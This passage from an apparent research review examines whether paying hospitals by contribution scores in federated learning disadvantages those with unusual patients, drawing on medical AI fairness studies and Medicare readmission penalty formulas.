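A hospital's score depended much more on which collection its scans came from than on its patients' age. In the 100/0 split by age, an NIH hospital earned 4.6 MU on average and the other hospitals about 7.0 MU. The two NIH hospitals supplied a third of the training scans. But if Pandl and colleagues pooled the test scans, as their description suggests, only 16 percent of the test set came from NIH patients, against 53 percent from MIMIC-CXR. A small share of the test set lowers a hospital's score whatever its patients are like. Different scanners or labelling practices could also explain the gap, and the experiments cannot separate these causes.

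Whether a hospital with a low score loses money depends on who funds the payments. If each hospital pays 10 MU into the pool and the unused part is returned equally, a hospital in the 100/0 split by age breaks even if it earns 6.2 MU. The old-patient hospitals from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR would still profit slightly, by 0.4 and 0.8 MU. Both NIH hospitals would lose 1.6 MU, regardless of their patients' age. With an outside funder, every hospital would gain, because every score was positive.

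### Two collections with swapped names

These payments differ from those in the article because its discussion of rewards swaps the NIH and CheXpert figures. For the 100/0 split by sex, the article lists payments of 3.968 and 5.725 MU for the CheXpert hospitals, but these are exactly what the pay rule gives for the NIH hospitals' Shapley values of 3.307 and 4.771 AUROC points. The accuracy payments for the other splits are swapped in the same way.

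The article's summary lists the NIH hospitals as the lowest contributors but the CheXpert hospitals as the lowest earners, which is a contradiction because every hospital receives the same rate per point. An earlier preprint contains the same contradiction, so the journal's typesetting did not introduce it.

The mistake is probably in the discussion of payments, not in the Shapley values. Pandl and colleagues also state in the text that the NIH hospitals had lower Shapley values than the others. They report that wrong labels had a much larger effect for the NIH hospitals, and the pair with the largest effect starts from a payment that matches the NIH values. Their published code should show where the mistake is.

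The swap makes little difference to the main claim. Each comparison is between two hospitals from the same collection, so exchanging the names doesn't change how many pairs support or contradict the claim. But a reader who relies on the article's discussion would wrongly conclude that CheXpert hospitals earn the least for accuracy.

### Payments after labelling errors

Pandl and colleagues also tested whether the pay rule gives hospitals a reason to correct their labels. They assumed that all the original labels were correct, left them unchanged at one hospital in each pair, and randomly flipped 2.5, 5 or 7.5 percent of them at the other. They ran each setting 12 times. These error rates seem realistic, since an earlier estimate found that about 7.4 percent of CheXpert labels are wrong.

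The more labels they flipped, the less the hospital earned. In the example they report, presumably with 7.5 percent of labels flipped, payments fell from 6.91 to 6.07 MU (12 percent) in CheXpert, from 5.24 to 3.03 MU (42 percent) in NIH and from 7.01 to 5.85 MU (17 percent) in MIMIC-CXR.

The three hospitals with label errors lost 4.2 MU between them, and much of this money went to the hospitals with clean labels. The total paid to all six hospitals fell by only about 0.7 MU, which implies that the model lost only about 0.6 AUROC points. The NIH hospital with clean labels gained the most. It received 7.9 MU, compared with about 5 MU when its partner's labels were also correct, although its own scans and labels had not improved.

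The pay rule thus punishes errors much more heavily than their effect on the model would suggest. That is useful if the aim is to make hospitals check their labels. Whether a hospital would pay radiologists to reread 35,000 scans to recover 1 or 2 MU depends on what an MU is worth.

It is not clear why the NIH hospital lost so much more than the others. Rare diseases could be part of the reason. If 2 percent of a hospital's scans show a disease and the hospital flips 7.5 percent of the labels at random, it ends up with about four false positives for every true positive. If half of the scans show the disease, the same error rate produces about one false positive for every twelve true positives. A hospital where a disease is rare could therefore lose more money for the same error rate. Random flips may not predict well how much a hospital with misdiagnosed patients would lose.

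### How far the result applies

The 40 runs make the averages precise, but they all reuse the same three collections. The significance tests therefore show only that the differences are unlikely to come from the random seeds. Any conclusion about other hospitals rests on just three pairs of hospitals, and the results are inconsistent across them.

Pandl and colleagues also had no groups defined by race, income or insurance, and neither of their disfavoured groups was a small minority. In the 100/0 split by age, half of the hospitals treated old patients, and the test set had about as many old patients as young ones, so the difference in pay had to come mainly from how much each hospital's scans improved the model. The experiment therefore isolates that effect fairly well, but it is a poor guide to a consortium in which one hospital in ten treats most of the disfavoured patients, because the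 group's share of the test set and the scarcity of hospitals treating it would then affect pay as well.

Making the simulated hospitals equal in size has a similar drawback. It isolates the effect of patient mix, but real hospitals can differ greatly in size, and federated averaging gives larger ones more weight. A small hospital with disfavoured patients might score much lower than any in the simulation. Pandl and colleagues leave the effect of hospital size to future research.

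Pandl and colleagues also did not adjust for how hard each group is to diagnose. The age bias hardly changed when every hospital had equal numbers of young and old patients. In their summary, they attribute this to the algorithm alone, but it would also happen if old patients' scans were harder to read. They suggest that future work use measures that account for difficulty, such as calibration within each group (whether predicted risks match the actual rates of disease).

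### Under-represented groups in other data

The evidence about minorities comes from data other than X-rays. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, studied nine datasets in table form, where each row describes one person or object. Two contain medical records, on diabetes and liver disease, and a third is a survey on contraceptive use. The others cover subjects such as credit applications, software defects and crashes of climate simulations. The scores measured how much each row contributed to a model's accuracy, so they apply to single records rather than whole hospitals.

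Rare groups sometimes received low scores. In the contraception survey, one common approximation of the Shapley value often gave lower values to the rows of women with many children, who were under-represented. In German credit data, removing the rows with the lowest values worsened the imbalance between women and men. A simpler method, which only measures how much accuracy changes when one row is left out, generally had a smaller effect.

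Naggita and LaChance found a similar pattern for rare outcomes. Only 8.7 percent of the climate simulations had failed, and the failed simulations got lower values than the successful ones. A version of the Shapley value that scores each class separately largely removed this difference. But values could still cluster by group when the groups were defined by another attribute, so a method that protects patients with a rare disease might not protect patients from a rare background.

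These results fit the argument that accuracy scores undervalue small groups, but they show only that this can happen. The effect varied with the dataset, the scoring method and the treatment of missing entries, and the two clearest examples of an undervalued group did not come from hospital records. A hospital's score also depends on the combined records of thousands of patients, so it could be high even if many of those records had low individual values, as long as no other hospital's records could replace them.

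Pejo tested whether the participants who most improve a model's accuracy also help to make it fair. He compared participants' accuracy and fairness scores using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Across eight settings, with 4 or 20 participants whose data were similar or different, the correlations ranged from −0.162 to 0.009. With 20 participants, all were within 0.04 of zero.

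A correlation near zero means that paying for accuracy would not systematically reward or penalise participants who reduce bias. This result is too weak to support Pandl and colleagues' claim, because hospitals with disfavoured patients lose money only if their accuracy scores tend to be lower. But it gives a consortium little reason to expect that paying for accuracy alone will also make the model fairer.

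None of this data was medical. Pejo used census records to predict income, with sex as the sensitive attribute. He also used small pictures of objects such as animals and vehicles. The pictures had no natural groups, so he turned 5 percent of each class grey and treated the grey ones as a group. The model was already almost perfectly fair to this group, so no participant could improve its fairness much.

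His measure of fairness, demographic parity, would also be a strange one for diagnosis, because it requires the model to give a certain answer equally often in every group. If 10 percent of old patients and 2 percent of young patients have pneumonia, a perfect model would violate it. Pandl and colleagues' difference in AUROC doesn't have this problem, so a medical study using their measure might find a different correlation.

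### Scores that depend on the method

A hospital's score depends partly on choices unrelated to which patients it treats, such as how to fill gaps in the data, although all these comparisons assume that the score reflects the hospital's data. Naggita and LaChance took complete datasets, deleted 1, 10 or 30 percent of the entries and filled the gaps using twelve different methods. The value assigned to a row could change a lot depending on the method, even if the row had no missing entries.

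One of their comparisons used the contraception survey with 30 percent of entries missing. They ranked all rows by value twice, once after dropping every column with a gap and once after predicting the missing answers from the other answers. The agreement between the rankings was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Assuming no ties, the two methods would disagree about which row is worth more in about a third of all pairs. Dropping whole columns is drastic, so careful data cleaning may change the rankings less. Changes in the values of individual rows might also partly cancel out in a hospital's total.

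Naggita and LaChance argue that scores this unstable should not be used to set prices. A buyer who controls the data cleaning could choose the method that makes the data cheapest, and sellers have to hand over their data before they learn what it is worth. They think fixing the value of data in advance, independently of any model, would often be fairer and more consistent. For a hospital consortium, that could mean a flat payment per scan. A flat rate would prevent low scores from reducing payments to hospitals with unusual patients, but it would pay the same for a carelessly labelled scan as for a carefully labelled one.

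Federated training can also make contribution scores unstable, because they depend on how the server combines the hospitals' updates. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers almost always test these scores with plain federated averaging, while real systems often need more elaborate methods. They found that methods designed for participants with different data and methods designed to resist sabotage both substantially changed the scores, even when all participants were honest.

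Krum, one of the methods tested, shows how a hospital with unusual patients could be disadvantaged. With six hospitals and one suspected saboteur, the server measures how far each update is from its three nearest neighbours. It adopts the update with the smallest total distance and ignores the other five in that round. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's will tend to send an update far from the rest. The server would rarely choose that update, so the hospital's data would have little chance to improve the model or earn credit.

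Participants can also change the scores on purpose. Pejo and colleagues designed one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen rival's. Both worked in a range of settings. They are meant to leave the model's performance largely intact, so a consortium that monitors only accuracy might not notice them. A larger reward pool gives hospitals more reason to attack each other, though they may seem unlikely to do so.

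Averaging over many training runs can make scores steadier. In *FEDRANDOM*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) had the server randomly pick one of five ways of combining updates in each round. They repeated the training 30 times and averaged each participant's scores. They compared this with training once under each of eight fixed methods, in 324 scenarios with pictures of objects, clothing and handwritten digits. Scores from their procedure varied less in 94 percent of the scenarios.

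Credit varied widely between fixed methods. On one set of object pictures, a participant's share of the total credit typically varied by 5 to 7 percentage points (standard deviation). If the same were true of the 38 MU that Pandl and colleagues' hospitals shared, a hospital's payment would vary by about 2 MU or more, several times the gaps they found between hospitals with young and old patients. This comparison is rough because the data and scoring method were different. But Pandl and colleagues used only federated averaging, and their small age gaps might change with another way of combining updates.

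Steadier scores are not necessarily more correct. Geimer and colleagues also found that their averages were closer to the true contributions in 85 percent of scenarios, but they defined a participant's true contribution as its share of the training data. By that standard, a small hospital with patients nobody else treats would count as overpaid whenever its share of the payment exceeded its share of the scans.

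## Model accuracy in real hospitals, and how hospitals are paid for data

Model bias can lower a safety-net hospital's pay only if models perform worse for disadvantaged patients. Studies of real patients have mixed results. Many models make different errors for different racial groups, but differences in AUROC are mostly small, and some models rank Black or Medicaid patients more accurately than other patients. Differences in accuracy between hospitals can be as large as those between patient groups, and they can lower a hospital's contribution score even without model bias.

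### Race and insurance in medical imaging

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) made 117 classifiers by pairing each of nine public image models with each of 13 chest X-ray findings. They compared racial groups in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two collections that each come from one US hospital and that Pandl and colleagues also used.

AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 classifiers when patients from the two hospitals were pooled, but in none when each hospital was analyzed separately. All the Hispanic test patients and three quarters of the Black test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 77 percent of the Asian test patients came from CheXpert. In pooled data, a difference between the two hospitals can therefore look like a difference between races.

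This doesn't prove that the classifiers ranked all groups equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked racial groups was 6 AUROC points, and chance alone would produce about 4.6. A gap had to reach about 8 points to count as significant. The age bias in Pandl and colleagues' simulation was only about 5 points, so Lotfinia and colleagues' test could have missed a racial gap large enough to affect payments.

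Error rates differed much more clearly. Each classifier flagged an X-ray when its score passed a threshold that was the same for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the highest false alarm rate typically had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest rate. This difference was significant in 107 classifiers. In CheXpert, the typical difference was 6 per 100, and it was significant in 54 classifiers.

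Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical classifier raised a false alarm on 13 percent of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 percent of those from White patients. But it caught 50 percent of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients. A model produces this pattern when it gives one group lower scores overall, whether or not those patients are ill.

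A hospital could correct such a shift by setting a separate threshold for each group, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. They pretrained some models on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, but this did not narrow the gap in false alarms within hospitals. The typical gap was 9.6 points for these models and 8.9 points for models pretrained on the original mix. Paying hospitals for more scans from under-represented patients might therefore not narrow this kind of gap.

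The shift can still affect a contribution score because the overall AUROC also compares Hispanic patients with White patients. A model that scores Hispanic patients too low will rank some ill Hispanic patients below healthy White ones.

Differences in AUROC between insurance groups may reflect the patients' ages. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance in 59 of the 117 classifiers, which made insurance seem to matter more than race. But 81 percent of the Medicare patients' X-rays came from people aged 60 or older, compared with 28 percent for Medicaid. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, they found no significant insurance gap in AUROC, although this test could only detect gaps of about 11 points. AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 classifiers. On this evidence, a hospital with many older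 patients has more reason to worry about an accuracy reward than one with many Medicaid patients.

Other imaging studies found gaps more often. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or more accurate, but its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* examined nine models that graded COVID-19 pneumonia on X-rays from 814 patients. Only the winning model had no significant gap by sex, age, race or ethnicity on the main measure of agreement with radiologists.

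Some published gaps may be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so any remaining difference between races was accidental. When they treated every image as a separate patient, the difference in false alarms was significant about half the time, compared with about the expected 5 percent when they kept each patient's images together.

### Gaps in both directions in hospital records

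Models based on hospital records also make different errors by race. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* examined a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The model identified 65 percent of the White patients who were admitted, 54 percent of the Black patients and 49 percent of the Hispanic patients. Adding race to its inputs lowered the share to 43 percent for Black patients and 39 percent for Hispanic patients. The overall AUROC stayed at 0.84, so a consortium that paid only for overall AUROC would have paid about the same for either version.

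Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested four models that predict who will drop out of treatment for opioid addiction. Their false alarm rates were 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the share of dropouts they caught was also 22 to 25 points higher for Black patients.

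AUROC is higher for White patients in some studies, higher for Black patients in others, and nearly equal in the rest. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* found a higher AUROC for White patients. There was almost no gap between Black and White patients in *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, or in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, which tested a model that reads electrical recordings of the heart. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) found a slightly higher AUROC for Black children when predicting obesity (*Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*). Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in favour of Black adults when predicting who would keep using opioids after surgery (*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority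 patient subgroups*).

| What the model predicts | AUROC, Black patients | AUROC, White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Structural heart disease | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Childhood obesity | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Opioid use after surgery | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Campbell and colleagues used the records of 9,554 children in the Philadelphia area to predict obesity. Their best models reached an AUROC of 0.80 for children on Medicaid or a related public programme and 0.76 for the others. Asthma was one of the most useful predictors. Black children made up 25 percent of the sample but 49 percent of those with an earlier asthma diagnosis, and children on public insurance were also over-represented among those with the diagnosis. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models did better for these groups because diagnoses that help predict obesity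 were more common in them.

Ladhania and colleagues attribute their result to the mix of patients, because the Black patients varied more in predicted risk, illness and neighbourhood disadvantage. A varied group is easier to rank, since someone with years of severe pain is easier to tell from a healthy person than two average patients are from each other. When they matched each Black patient with the one or two most similar White patients, the AUROC among White patients rose from 0.86 to 0.88 or 0.89. This removed roughly a third to a half of the gap, so something else probably contributed too. Only 1,175 of the 24,040 patients were Black, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

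Ladhania and colleagues also warn that a high AUROC is not necessarily a good sign, because the differences between patients that make a group easy to rank may result from unequal care in the past.

An earlier case seemed to show a clear disadvantage for poorer patients. Several dozen research teams had used a benchmark based on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, to predict deaths in hospital. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) found that the benchmark's model did worse for Medicaid patients than for privately insured ones, although the two groups had almost the same death rate (8.5 and 8.3 percent). The model also did worse for Black patients than for White patients.

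They then tested the model on records from Stanford. The Medicaid gap disappeared, but the gap for Black patients remained. When they retrained the model on Stanford's records, the Medicaid gap came back and the gap for Black patients grew. The Stanford data included only 354 intensive-care stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death, and the test set for the retrained model was smaller still. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, but chance is a less likely explanation for it because it appears at both hospitals.

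More recent work on intensive care shows smaller differences by race than by age. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, AUROC for predicting death within 30 days ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across racial groups. It was 0.95 for patients under 50 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or older.

There is little direct evidence on income, and most studies use insurance or neighbourhood as a substitute. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) studied 114,311 patients of UC Davis Health in California. The health system's model estimated each patient's risk of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next year, and staff used the estimates to decide whom to offer extra help. The model underestimated the risk of hospitalisation for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods relative to people elsewhere, and for Black, Hispanic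 and Asian American patients relative to White patients.

Such an error probably matters less for a contribution score based on AUROC than for payments that depend on predicted risks, such as Medicare's readmission penalties.

### Gaps between hospitals

A model may also be less accurate at one hospital than another for reasons unrelated to race or income, such as differences in scanners, record-keeping or case mix (how ill and how varied the patients are).

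*From Data to Value*, by Garcia Santa Cruz, Shoshtarian Malak and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of models that outline organs or tumours on scans. The overlap between the model's outline and the correct one fell by up to 25 percent when hospitals took their images in very different ways. Hospitals can reduce such differences by converting their data to a common format, but this is slow. Only 12 of the 107 federated studies that Li and colleagues reviewed described how the researchers had converted the data.

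Records differ between hospitals too. Ratings of how readily patients opened their eyes were missing for about 1 percent of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and 14 percent at Stanford. The MIMIC-III model's AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.827 when Röösli and colleagues tested it at Stanford, then rose to 0.872 after they retrained it there. The first model evidently did worse at Stanford because it was trained on another hospital's records, not because Stanford's patients were harder to predict.

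*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* found something similar for a tool that predicts how well nursing home residents manage daily activities. Its AUROC for predicting residents' current abilities was about 0.69 with one set of models and 0.94 with another. AUROC never differed by more than 1.3 points between women and men.

A hospital's mix of patients affects AUROC even if the model, equipment and records are identical. The heart model had an AUROC of 0.78 for men and 0.80 for women, but only 0.77 for patients under 65, 0.75 for those aged 65 to 79 and 0.73 for older patients. It did worse within each age band than among men or women as a whole, no doubt partly because heart disease becomes more common with age, so it is easy to rank an ill 85-year-old above a healthy 40-year-old. Those easy comparisons disappear within a single age band. A hospital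 that treats only very old people would therefore seem to have a worse model than a general hospital using the same one.

To see how this could affect pay, suppose six hospitals of equal size train a model together, and the sixth has an old, noisy scanner. The model diagnoses 84 percent of patients correctly at the first five hospitals and 70 percent at the sixth. Within each hospital, it is equally accurate for young and old patients. Old people make up 20 percent of patients at the first five hospitals and 80 percent at the sixth.

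When all patients are pooled, the model is right for 83 percent of young patients and 78 percent of old ones. The whole gap comes from the scanner, but pooling makes the model look biased by age.

The sixth hospital also earns less. Suppose guessing is right half the time, and each hospital's scans improve accuracy only on images from its own type of scanner. The first five hospitals together raise accuracy on their images to 34 points above guessing, and the sixth raises it to 20 points above guessing on its own images. After weighting by each scanner type's share of the test set, each of the first five contributes 5.7 points and the sixth contributes 3.3. If a pool of 60 MU is divided in proportion to these contributions, the first five receive 10.7 MU each and the sixth receives 6.3.

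The harm that Pandl and colleagues describe can therefore occur even if the first step in their argument doesn't hold. If hospitals with many disadvantaged patients have worse scanners or less complete records, they may earn less from an accuracy reward even if the model treats all groups alike. In the example, a better scanner could close the gap, but collecting more scans of old patients on the same machine would probably do little to close it.

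Something like this may have happened in the simulation, where hospitals with NIH scans earned much less than the others, regardless of their patients' age. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that fairness evaluations report results for each hospital separately. This would help a consortium tell whether a low score comes from the patients or from the data.

### What hospitals receive for their data

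Medical consortia seem to rarely pay hospitals based on how much they contribute. Pandl and colleagues note that most federated learning systems give every participant the finished model, regardless of how much each contributed. In these systems, a hospital's reward is access to the model.

This kind of payment can also be unequal, because a model is worth less to a hospital where it works less well. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite a study of heart risk that raised the AUROC at every participating hospital, by up to 8 percent. A hospital with a smaller gain does the same work for less benefit.

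Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe four of Europe's large federations. One, EUCAIM, links more than 25 collections of cancer images. Another, the European Platform for Neurodegenerative Diseases, connects over 100 groups of study participants and funds shared analysis tools and common data descriptions. Such support lowers the cost of taking part and does not depend on how much a hospital's data improve a model.

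The 2025 regulation that created the European Health Data Space, the EU's legal framework for sharing health data across borders, similarly ties fees for reusing data to the cost of providing them. These fees can cover a hospital's expenses for preparing its records. A hospital with unusual patients would not be paid less because its data added little to a model's accuracy. It would not make a profit either, so the fees would not pay for a new scanner.

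The closest thing to contribution-based pay in a working medical system comes from China. In *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) report that the company Yidu Cloud had used contribution scores since March 2021 to build models with eight medical institutions. To their knowledge, this was the first successful deployment of its kind in healthcare. The models' average accuracy was 2.62 percent higher than under the company's previous system.

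Payment was part of the reason for building the system. *CAreFL*, a set of slides by Liu about the system, gives the example of a drug company that trains a model on several hospitals' data and needs to divide a payment fairly among them. The slides show that the system also uses the calculations behind the scores to find the sub-group of hospitals whose combined model performs best, and uses it to improve the shared model. This step might leave out a hospital whose unusual patients made the model slightly less accurate overall. Those patients could then get a worse model even if nobody paid by score.

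Three general searches of PubMed, arXiv and the web, and four searches for the Chinese system, found no medical federation that pays hospitals by contribution score, though private contracts that do so could exist. The searches covered federated learning but not commercial data networks, which might pay hospitals per record, in company shares or with part of the revenue. A fee per record would favour large hospitals over small ones.

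*Integration of Federated Learning and Blockchain in Health Care* proposes rewarding participants with digital tokens for the accuracy of their local models, the diversity of their data and their compliance with rules. A hospital with unusual patients could earn more for diversity but less for accuracy if those patients are hard to diagnose. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) suggests that access to shared clinical knowledge could depend on contribution, but also that smaller and poorer hospitals should not be systematically disadvantaged. These aims may conflict, since a small rural hospital is likely to contribute little and may need the knowledge most.

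Outside medicine, at least one company has started to base payments on each data source's estimated Shapley value. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a service from the search start-up Parallel that pays publishers and data providers this way when AI agents use their work. Computing these values is therefore probably not what stops hospitals from adopting similar payments. A more basic obstacle may be that few medical consortia train models outside simulations, and even fewer have a buyer with money to divide.

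## Hospital penalties calculated from risk models

Payments for improving a shared model are still rare, but Medicare already uses risk adjustment to set hospital penalties. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, fits its models to hospitals' billing records but doesn't pay hospitals for improving them. A hospital's income depends on how its patients' outcomes compare with the predictions, so a model that predicts too few readmissions for poor patients can cost the hospital money.

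### Three Medicare programmes

CMS runs three such programmes for general hospitals. The figures below are estimates for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. They come from a summary by HFMA (2026), an association for healthcare finance professionals.

| Programme | What CMS measures | Effect on payment | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | Unplanned returns within 30 days, for six conditions | Cut of up to 3 percent | 2,358 of 2,832 hospitals lose money |
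| Value-based purchasing | Deaths, complications, infections, patient surveys, spending | CMS withholds 2 percent from every hospital and shares it out by score | Pool of $1.9 billion |
| Hospital-acquired conditions | Five infection measures and one broader safety measure | Cut of 1 percent for the worst quarter | 721 of 2,891 hospitals lose money |

In value-based purchasing, a hospital earns points on each measure for its performance or its improvement, whichever earns more. CMS estimated from the previous year's scores that 48 percent of hospitals would get back less than they paid in. The measures of deaths and complications work much like the readmissions measures, but other scores, such as patients' ratings of their nurses, depend much less on a prediction of risk. In the programme for hospital-acquired conditions, CMS averages six scores and penalises the worst-scoring quarter of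 hospitals, no matter how much hospitals improve overall.

### From patient records to a payment cut

The readmissions programme depends most directly on a risk model. It started in October 2012 and covers heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, heart bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements. Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2024 Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023) and HFMA's summary describe the calculation, which works roughly as follows for each condition:

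1. CMS takes the records of Medicare patients whom the hospital treated and sent home. It counts those who had an unplanned return to any general hospital within 30 days, whatever the reason.
2. It fits a logistic regression to patients from all hospitals. The inputs describe each patient's age and illnesses. The model also estimates one number for each hospital, which is higher if its patients return more often than their age and illnesses would suggest.
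3. It calculates each patient's chance of returning if an average hospital had treated them. The sum of these chances is the expected number of readmissions.
4. It repeats the sum with the hospital's own number in place of the average. CMS calls the result the predicted number.
5. It divides the predicted number by the expected number to get the excess readmission ratio.
6. If the hospital had at least 25 such patients and its ratio is above a threshold, the excess counts towards a penalty.
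7. It multiplies the excess by the condition's share of the hospital's Medicare payments, adds up the six conditions and caps the total at 3 percent.

In symbols, patient $i$ at hospital $j$ has a chance $p_{ij}$ of returning, with

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \beta \cdot x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ stands for the patient's age and illnesses and $\alpha_j$ is the hospital's own number. The ratio and the payment cut are then

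$$\text{ERR}_j = \frac{\sum_i p(\alpha_j, x_{ij})}{\sum_i p(\bar\alpha, x_{ij})} \qquad \text{cut}_j = \min\Big(0.03,\ \sum_c s_c \max(\text{ERR}_{jc} - T_c,\, 0)\Big)$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average hospital's number, $s_c$ is the share of payments that comes from condition $c$, and $T_c$ is the threshold. The threshold was 1 for every hospital until fiscal 2018.

CMS's *New Stratified Methodology Hospital-Level Impact File User Guide* (2017) describes the predicted number of readmissions as adjusted for reliability. This means that the model pulls each hospital's result towards the average, so the predicted number differs from the actual count. The pull is stronger for hospitals with few patients, because a handful of readmissions could be due to chance.

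The cut then applies to all of the hospital's Medicare stays that year, including those for other conditions, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. It reduces only the basic price of each stay, not the supplements that some hospitals receive for treating poor patients or training doctors.

### A penalty for average care

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 heart failure patients over two years, and 200 of them return within a month. Many are poor, and some can't afford their medicines, while others have nobody at home to look after them. An average hospital with the same patients would also have seen 200 return. But the model has no information about poverty, and its expected number is 170.

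Without the pull towards the average, the ratio is 200/170, or 1.18. By this measure the hospital has 18 percent too many readmissions, so it loses money even though its care is average. If the pull removed a fifth of the difference, the predicted number would be 194 and the ratio 1.14, still well above 1.

The loss in dollars depends on how much of the hospital's Medicare income comes from heart failure. If Medicare pays the hospital $60 million a year in total base payments, including $6,000 for each of 500 heart failure stays, heart failure accounts for $3 million of the total. With a ratio of 1.18, a threshold of 1 and no excess for the other conditions, the cut is 0.88 percent of total base payments, or about $529,000 a year.

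The 30 "excess" readmissions, 15 a year at $6,000 each, cost Medicare $90,000 a year. The penalty is almost six times as large because the formula takes 18 percent of the payments for all 500 first stays. The 2018 *Report to the Congress* by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, confirms that the formula uses payments for first stays and adds that the formula is set in statute, so only Congress can change it.

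The multiple is one divided by the expected readmission rate, which is 17 percent here. For an operation with an expected rate of 5 percent, the multiple would be 20. Small errors in the expected number of readmissions can therefore be expensive, especially where readmissions are rare.

### Who loses money

Penalised hospitals had a larger share of Black patients from the programme's first year, fiscal 2013, when CMS penalised 2,210 of 3,263 hospitals. According to *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, Black people made up 12.0 percent of patients at the average penalised hospital and 7.3 percent at the others. The penalised hospitals were also larger, more often urban and more often tied to a medical school, so the difference may not be due to race itself.

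Banerjee, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2022), in *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals*, followed 1,915 hospitals from 2009 to 2016. They counted a hospital as safety-net if it was in the top quarter for patients on income-based public benefits. CMS penalised 72 percent of safety-net hospitals in all four years from 2013 to 2016, compared with 59 percent of other hospitals.

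Safety-net hospitals were penalized more often than other hospitals, but their average penalty was larger only at first. In 2013 it was 0.37 percent of payments, compared with 0.28 percent at other hospitals. By 2016 it was 0.48 percent, compared with 0.52 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

Readmission rates differed only slightly between safety-net hospitals and others. In 2009, 25.2 percent of heart failure patients at safety-net hospitals were readmitted, compared with 24.2 percent at other hospitals, and the gaps for heart attacks and pneumonia were narrower. Rates then fell by about the same amount in both groups. Unlike value-based purchasing, the readmissions programme gives no credit for improvement, so a hospital that starts slightly behind and improves as fast as the rest can be penalised every year.

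The evidence on the other two programmes concerns race more than income. Lown Institute's *Value-based care has an equity problem* reports a study by Aggarwal and colleagues that compared the fifth of hospitals where Black patients made up the largest share of Medicare stays with all other hospitals. Value-based purchasing lowered payments to 56 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second. After adjustment for size, teaching status and safety-net status, a difference of 8 percentage points remained. The first group was also more likely to lose money for readmissions and for hospital-acquired conditions, even after adjustment for safety-net status.

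The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes a study by Hsu and colleagues of infections at 628 hospitals. They concluded that value-based purchasing and the penalties for hospital-acquired conditions fell disproportionately on safety-net hospitals and brought patients no measurable benefit.

These studies show which hospitals lose money, but not why. A model that underestimates the risk of disadvantaged patients would explain the pattern, but worse care at those hospitals would explain it equally well.

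The penalties are small for most hospitals. In fiscal 2027, readmissions penalties equal 0.48 percent of payments to the penalized hospitals, which would be $288,000 a year for the hospital in the example. That is roughly the pay of a few nurses, and its effect on patients depends on how thin the hospital's margins are.

### Bias in readmission models

Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) conducted the most direct test of whether such models underestimate disadvantaged patients' risk. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* examined several models using records of 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. One was a CMS model of readmissions across many conditions, which the researchers tested with its published coefficients and again after retraining it on each state's patients. Patients counted as low-income if they lived in the poorest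 quarter of their state's zip codes.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the readmission rate was in the disadvantaged group.

| Comparison | Actual gap | Published CMS model | Retrained CMS model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income and other patients, Maryland | 2.14 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| Low-income and other patients, Florida | 2.43 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Black and White patients, Maryland | 1.64 | 0.55 | 1.70 |
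| Black and White patients, Florida | 3.20 | 0.74 | 2.96 |

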